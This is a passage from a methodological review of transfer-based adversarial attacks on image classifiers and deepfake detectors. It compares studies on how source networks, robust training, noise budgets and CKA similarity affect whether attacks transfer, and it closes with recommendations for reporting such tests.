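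They also tested whether some groups of detectors make better sources in general, for instance by comparing attacks from transformers on convolutional networks with attacks in the other direction. None of the differences was statistically significant. Direction can still matter for individual pairs, as it did for VGG-16 and ResNet-152 in earlier experiments, but here the match between source and target mattered more than the kind of source.

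The success rate also depends heavily on how the results from different sources are combined:

| Sources counted for each target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other detectors | 7.2% | 19.5% | not reported |
| Best for each picture, without detectors that share the target's design or include all its manipulated training pictures | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
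| Best for each picture, from all other detectors | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

With AutoAttack, a tester who averaged over source detectors would report a success rate of about 7%, although for 92% of the pictures at least one of the other 59 detectors yields a working attack. A tester who used only one poorly matched source could easily find almost no working attacks.

Mamede and colleagues point out that the higher figures are upper limits, because choosing the best source for each picture requires the target's answers. In the restricted comparison, an attacker has 30 or 40 sources and two attacks, which gives 60 to 80 tries per picture. The restriction also allows sources with the same kind of pretraining as the target, and sharing that property helped CW-EOT most.

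The study has no random control with the same number of tries, which matters because many of the detectors were weak. On a mixture of manipulations, they ranked a manipulated picture above a real one only 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some of their correct answers were probably close calls that a small change of any kind could reverse. Trying 60 to 80 random patterns on each picture would show how much of the 64.5% comes from such cases.

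### Are robust networks better sources?

Adversarially trained networks resist small perturbations, but researchers disagree about whether they are good sources of attacks on other networks. Awad and colleagues found that they are, against every kind of target tested. They made attacks on four adversarially trained networks and on ordinary versions of the same four, then measured the accuracy of eight larger networks under these attacks, also in both versions. On the adversarially trained targets, attacks from adversarially trained sources left an average accuracy of 13.2%, compared with 48.1% for attacks from ordinary sources. On the ordinary targets, the figures were 26.6% and 32.9%. Both sets of attacks were tested on the same targets and pictures, so mistakes that the targets make without noise don't affect the comparison.

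In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) got a different result for ordinary targets. They ran nine attacks on 181 networks, some ordinary and some "defended", meaning their developers had made them more robust, for example by adversarial training. The table shows the average increase in the targets' error rates from the attacks, in percentage points.

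| Source network | CIFAR-10, ordinary targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, ordinary targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust defended network | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended network | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust defended network | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

The studies agree that robust sources work better on robust targets. Their real disagreement is about ordinary targets, and they differ in several ways that could explain it:

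| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Robust sources | Trained by the researchers with a budget of 2 | Taken from RobustBench, a public collection that tests networks at budgets of 8 (CIFAR-10) and 4 (ImageNet) |
| Attack | One momentum attack that averages gradients over 20 brightness levels | Nine attacks of different kinds |
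| Attack budget | 16 | 8 (CIFAR-10) and 4 (ImageNet) |
| Measure | Accuracy with the noise added | Error rate with and without the noise |

The budget used to train the source may be the most important difference. According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), adversarial training makes a network a better source when the budget is small but not when it is large. Awad and colleagues trained their networks with a small budget, and those in RobustBench were probably trained with larger ones.

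The attack's budget may also matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed a plain iterative attack on an adversarially trained Swin transformer at ε = 16, and it fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of pictures. The same attack computed on an ordinary ResNet50 fooled three of those networks on only 6.2% of pictures. But at ε = 4, an attack computed on an adversarially trained ResNet50 fooled the ordinary ResNet50 on just 5.6% of pictures. The tests at the two budgets used different sources, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget. Attacking the same targets at ε = 4 and ε = 16, with sources trained at several budgets, would separate the effect of the attack's budget from that of the source.

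Part of the gap on ordinary targets may also simply reflect the number of source networks. Fenaux and colleagues used the ordinary sources that each attack's inventors recommended, if there were any, and some attacks may have had several, whereas each defended source was a single network.

One of the nine attacks, LGV, worked well against ordinary targets even when the source was defended. LGV first trains the source further at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues think undoes some of the source's robustness. On CIFAR-10, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 89.5 points with the most robust source, nearly as much as with ordinary sources (92.5 points).

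Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust networks make better sources. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as sources to attack the other defended networks. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a source's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and they concluded that the source's robustness isn't a significant factor.

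Ten sources are too few to establish this. A correlation of 0.5 measured across ten sources has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so there could be a strong link or none. The result also doesn't contradict Awad and colleagues, who compared robust sources with ordinary ones rather than with each other.

Awad and colleagues think that robust networks rely on meaningful parts of an object, which other networks also recognise. In a picture of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced a robust network lay on the bird's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version was influenced more by feather texture and background. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example pictures.

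A tester who doesn't know how the target was trained should use both ordinary and defended networks as sources. Against defended CIFAR-10 networks, the best attack from an ordinary source added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate, while the best from a defended source added 17.2.

### Can tests overstate transfer?

A single poorly matched source makes a target look more robust than it is, but a large noise budget can make it look less robust. Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticise the common practice of attacking from one source network at ε = 16 and counting any wrong label as a success. They argue that noise this strong may damage the picture enough to confuse many networks, even if they share no weakness. When their best attack, OPS, had to produce a chosen label, it succeeded on 11.7% of pictures at ε = 16 and 0.3% at ε = 4.

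They object to the large budget and to counting any wrong label, but not to using a single source, which their stricter tests also do. Damage to the picture also can't be the whole explanation. The plain iterative attack from ResNet50 rarely fooled the other networks at the same budget, so changing pixel values by up to 16 isn't enough by itself. OPS might still produce coarser patterns that damage the picture more. A control could test this by using OPS's perturbations with their phases scrambled.

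A badly chosen source can also mislead a tester when the noise budget is small. In another experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed different picture-cleaning defences in front of one ResNet50, computed attacks at ε = 4 through one cleaner and tested them against the others. Attacks computed through a simple averaging filter fooled the network behind DiffPure, a defence based on an image generator, on 7.4% of pictures, compared with 63.6% for attacks computed through a different generator-based cleaner. A tester who had tried only the averaging filter would have thought DiffPure very effective. This wasn't a full black-box test, because the attacker knew the classifier in both cases.

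Using only pictures that every source and target network labels correctly without noise makes the networks easy to compare. But it leaves out pictures that some of them mislabel, so the results may overstate how robust the networks are in ordinary use. A tester with one target can keep most of these pictures by requiring only that the target label them correctly without noise.

### Choosing sources by similarity

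*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* proposes testing with some source networks that resemble the target and others that don't. Similar networks probably share many weaknesses, so attacks from a similar source should transfer well. But attacks from several near-identical sources would keep exposing the same weaknesses, and adding a dissimilar source might expose others.

The proposal measures similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how two networks arrange the same pictures. Run n pictures through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. Let K be an n × n table in which K_ij is the dot product of the first network's activations for pictures i and j, and let L be the same table for the second network. Then

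$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\;\text{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and **1** is a column of n ones. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages, so adding a constant to all the activations doesn't change the result, which lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose each layer has one unit and there are three pictures. If the unit's activations are 1, 1 and 0 in one network and 1, 0 and 1 in the other, CKA is 0.25. If both units respond identically, CKA is 1. Renumbering or rotating a network's units leaves all the dot products unchanged, so CKA can detect when two layers hold the same information in different coordinates.

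The proposal suggests at least one source with a CKA of about 0.55 or more and at least one with 0.35 or less, preferably with five or more sources in total. These thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared many convolutional networks. Their scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean, so for many targets a tester may not find sources for both.

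The evidence that CKA predicts transfer is mixed. Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree that predicted the success of some transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The proposal to combine similar and dissimilar sources was not accompanied by an experiment. In the deepfake study, shared design mattered most for one attack and shared pretraining for the other, so a single similarity score is unlikely to rank the sources correctly for both.

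CKA between hidden layers also requires the target's activations. The proposal is meant for developers who test their own network before release, and they have these activations. An outside tester doesn't, but can use the target's scores instead. If the target returns only labels, the tester can set L_ij to 1 when pictures i and j get the same label and 0 otherwise.

These substitutes compare only the networks' final outputs, so they give little information about early layers, where networks share the edge and stripe detectors that many universal patterns excite. Accurate networks also agree on most labels, so nearly every accurate source network would look similar to the target if we compared labels alone.

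An outside tester can still calculate CKA between the sources and pick ones that differ from one another. If the target accepts queries, a small pilot test is more direct. The tester tries patterns from each candidate source on perhaps 100 pictures and keeps a varied set that includes the most successful sources. The full test then uses new pictures, because some sources may have done well in the pilot partly by luck.

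### What Contract And Conquer guarantees

Chistyakova and Pautov prove that, under certain assumptions, their method, Contract And Conquer, must find an error in the target. After each attack that fails to transfer, the method retrains its source network on the failed picture and the target's label for it, then searches a smaller region.

Let z_j be the attacked picture from round j, t the factor by which the search shrinks (less than 1), and R the radius of the original search region. The distance between one attacked picture and the next is then limited by

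$$\|z_j - z_{j-1}\|_\infty \leq t^{\,j-1} R$$

By round j, the source has learned to give the previous picture, z_{j−1}, the same label as the target does, and its score for that label leads every other score by more than 2m. Suppose also that no score changes by more than G times the largest change in any pixel value. When

$$t^{\,j-1} R < \frac{m}{G}$$

the step from z_{j−1} to z_j changes each score by less than m, so the leading label stays ahead. The source therefore gives both pictures the same label. But z_j fools the source, so this label is wrong. The source learned the label of z_{j−1} from the target, which means that the target had already mislabelled z_{j−1}.

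The proof assumes that the source assigns the target's label to every training picture by a sufficient margin, that its scores do not change too fast, and that the attack on it succeeds in every round. Chistyakova and Pautov call these assumptions mild and say that a suitable source can meet them in practice.

The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the attack on the source keeps succeeding. Suppose the target labels every picture within the radius R correctly. The source then learns the correct label for each picture that fails to fool the target, and once the search region is small enough, it labels everything in that region correctly too. The attack on the source must then fail, so the guarantee no longer applies. The method therefore guarantees only that either the target makes a mistake or one of the assumptions eventually fails.

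If the method fails, that doesn't prove the target is robust. The attack may have been too weak to find an error in the source, or the source may not have learned the target's answers well enough. Chistyakova and Pautov want to prove that a network is not robust, and the method is suited only to that.

The guarantee can also take many rounds to apply. In the experiments, t was 0.99 and R was 0.125, or about 32 on the 0–255 scale. With m = 0.1 and G = 10, which are values assumed here for illustration, the distance limit would fall below m/G only after about 250 rounds. The experiments allowed 500 queries per picture and used 300 of them for the first training set. If each round submits ten attacked pictures, the remaining queries allow about 20 rounds, in which the limit falls by only 18%. The 100% success rate is therefore a good experimental result but probably owes little to the theorem.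 (With labels only, the average change on ResNet50 was 39, which is more than R, so the experiments apparently searched a wider region than the one in the proof.)

### What to report

A reader can judge a black-box transfer test only if its authors report at least the following:

- The noise budget and its scale, along with the PSNR. Results at both a small and a large budget, such as ε = 4 and ε = 16, show whether the attack depends on strong noise.
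- The number of pictures, how the tester chose them, and how many the target labelled correctly without noise. Success rates should count only those pictures.
- A random control with the same budget, the same PSNR and the same number of tries per picture. If the claim is that the pattern's shape matters, the test also needs a phase-scrambled control.
- Every source network that the tester tried, including those that failed, with its design, pretraining, training data and any adversarial training. If the target's answers influenced the choice of sources, the report should say so.
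- The attack used on each source and how often it fooled that source, so that readers can tell weak transfer from a failed attack.
- The success rate for each source, the share of pictures fooled by at least one source, and the number of tries behind that share. If no label changed, the 95% upper bound should replace a bare "0%", together with the noise or library of patterns that it covers.
- A check by people who don't know the network's answers on whether a random sample of the failing pictures still show what the original labels say. The success rate should come with the share of pictures that passed this check.
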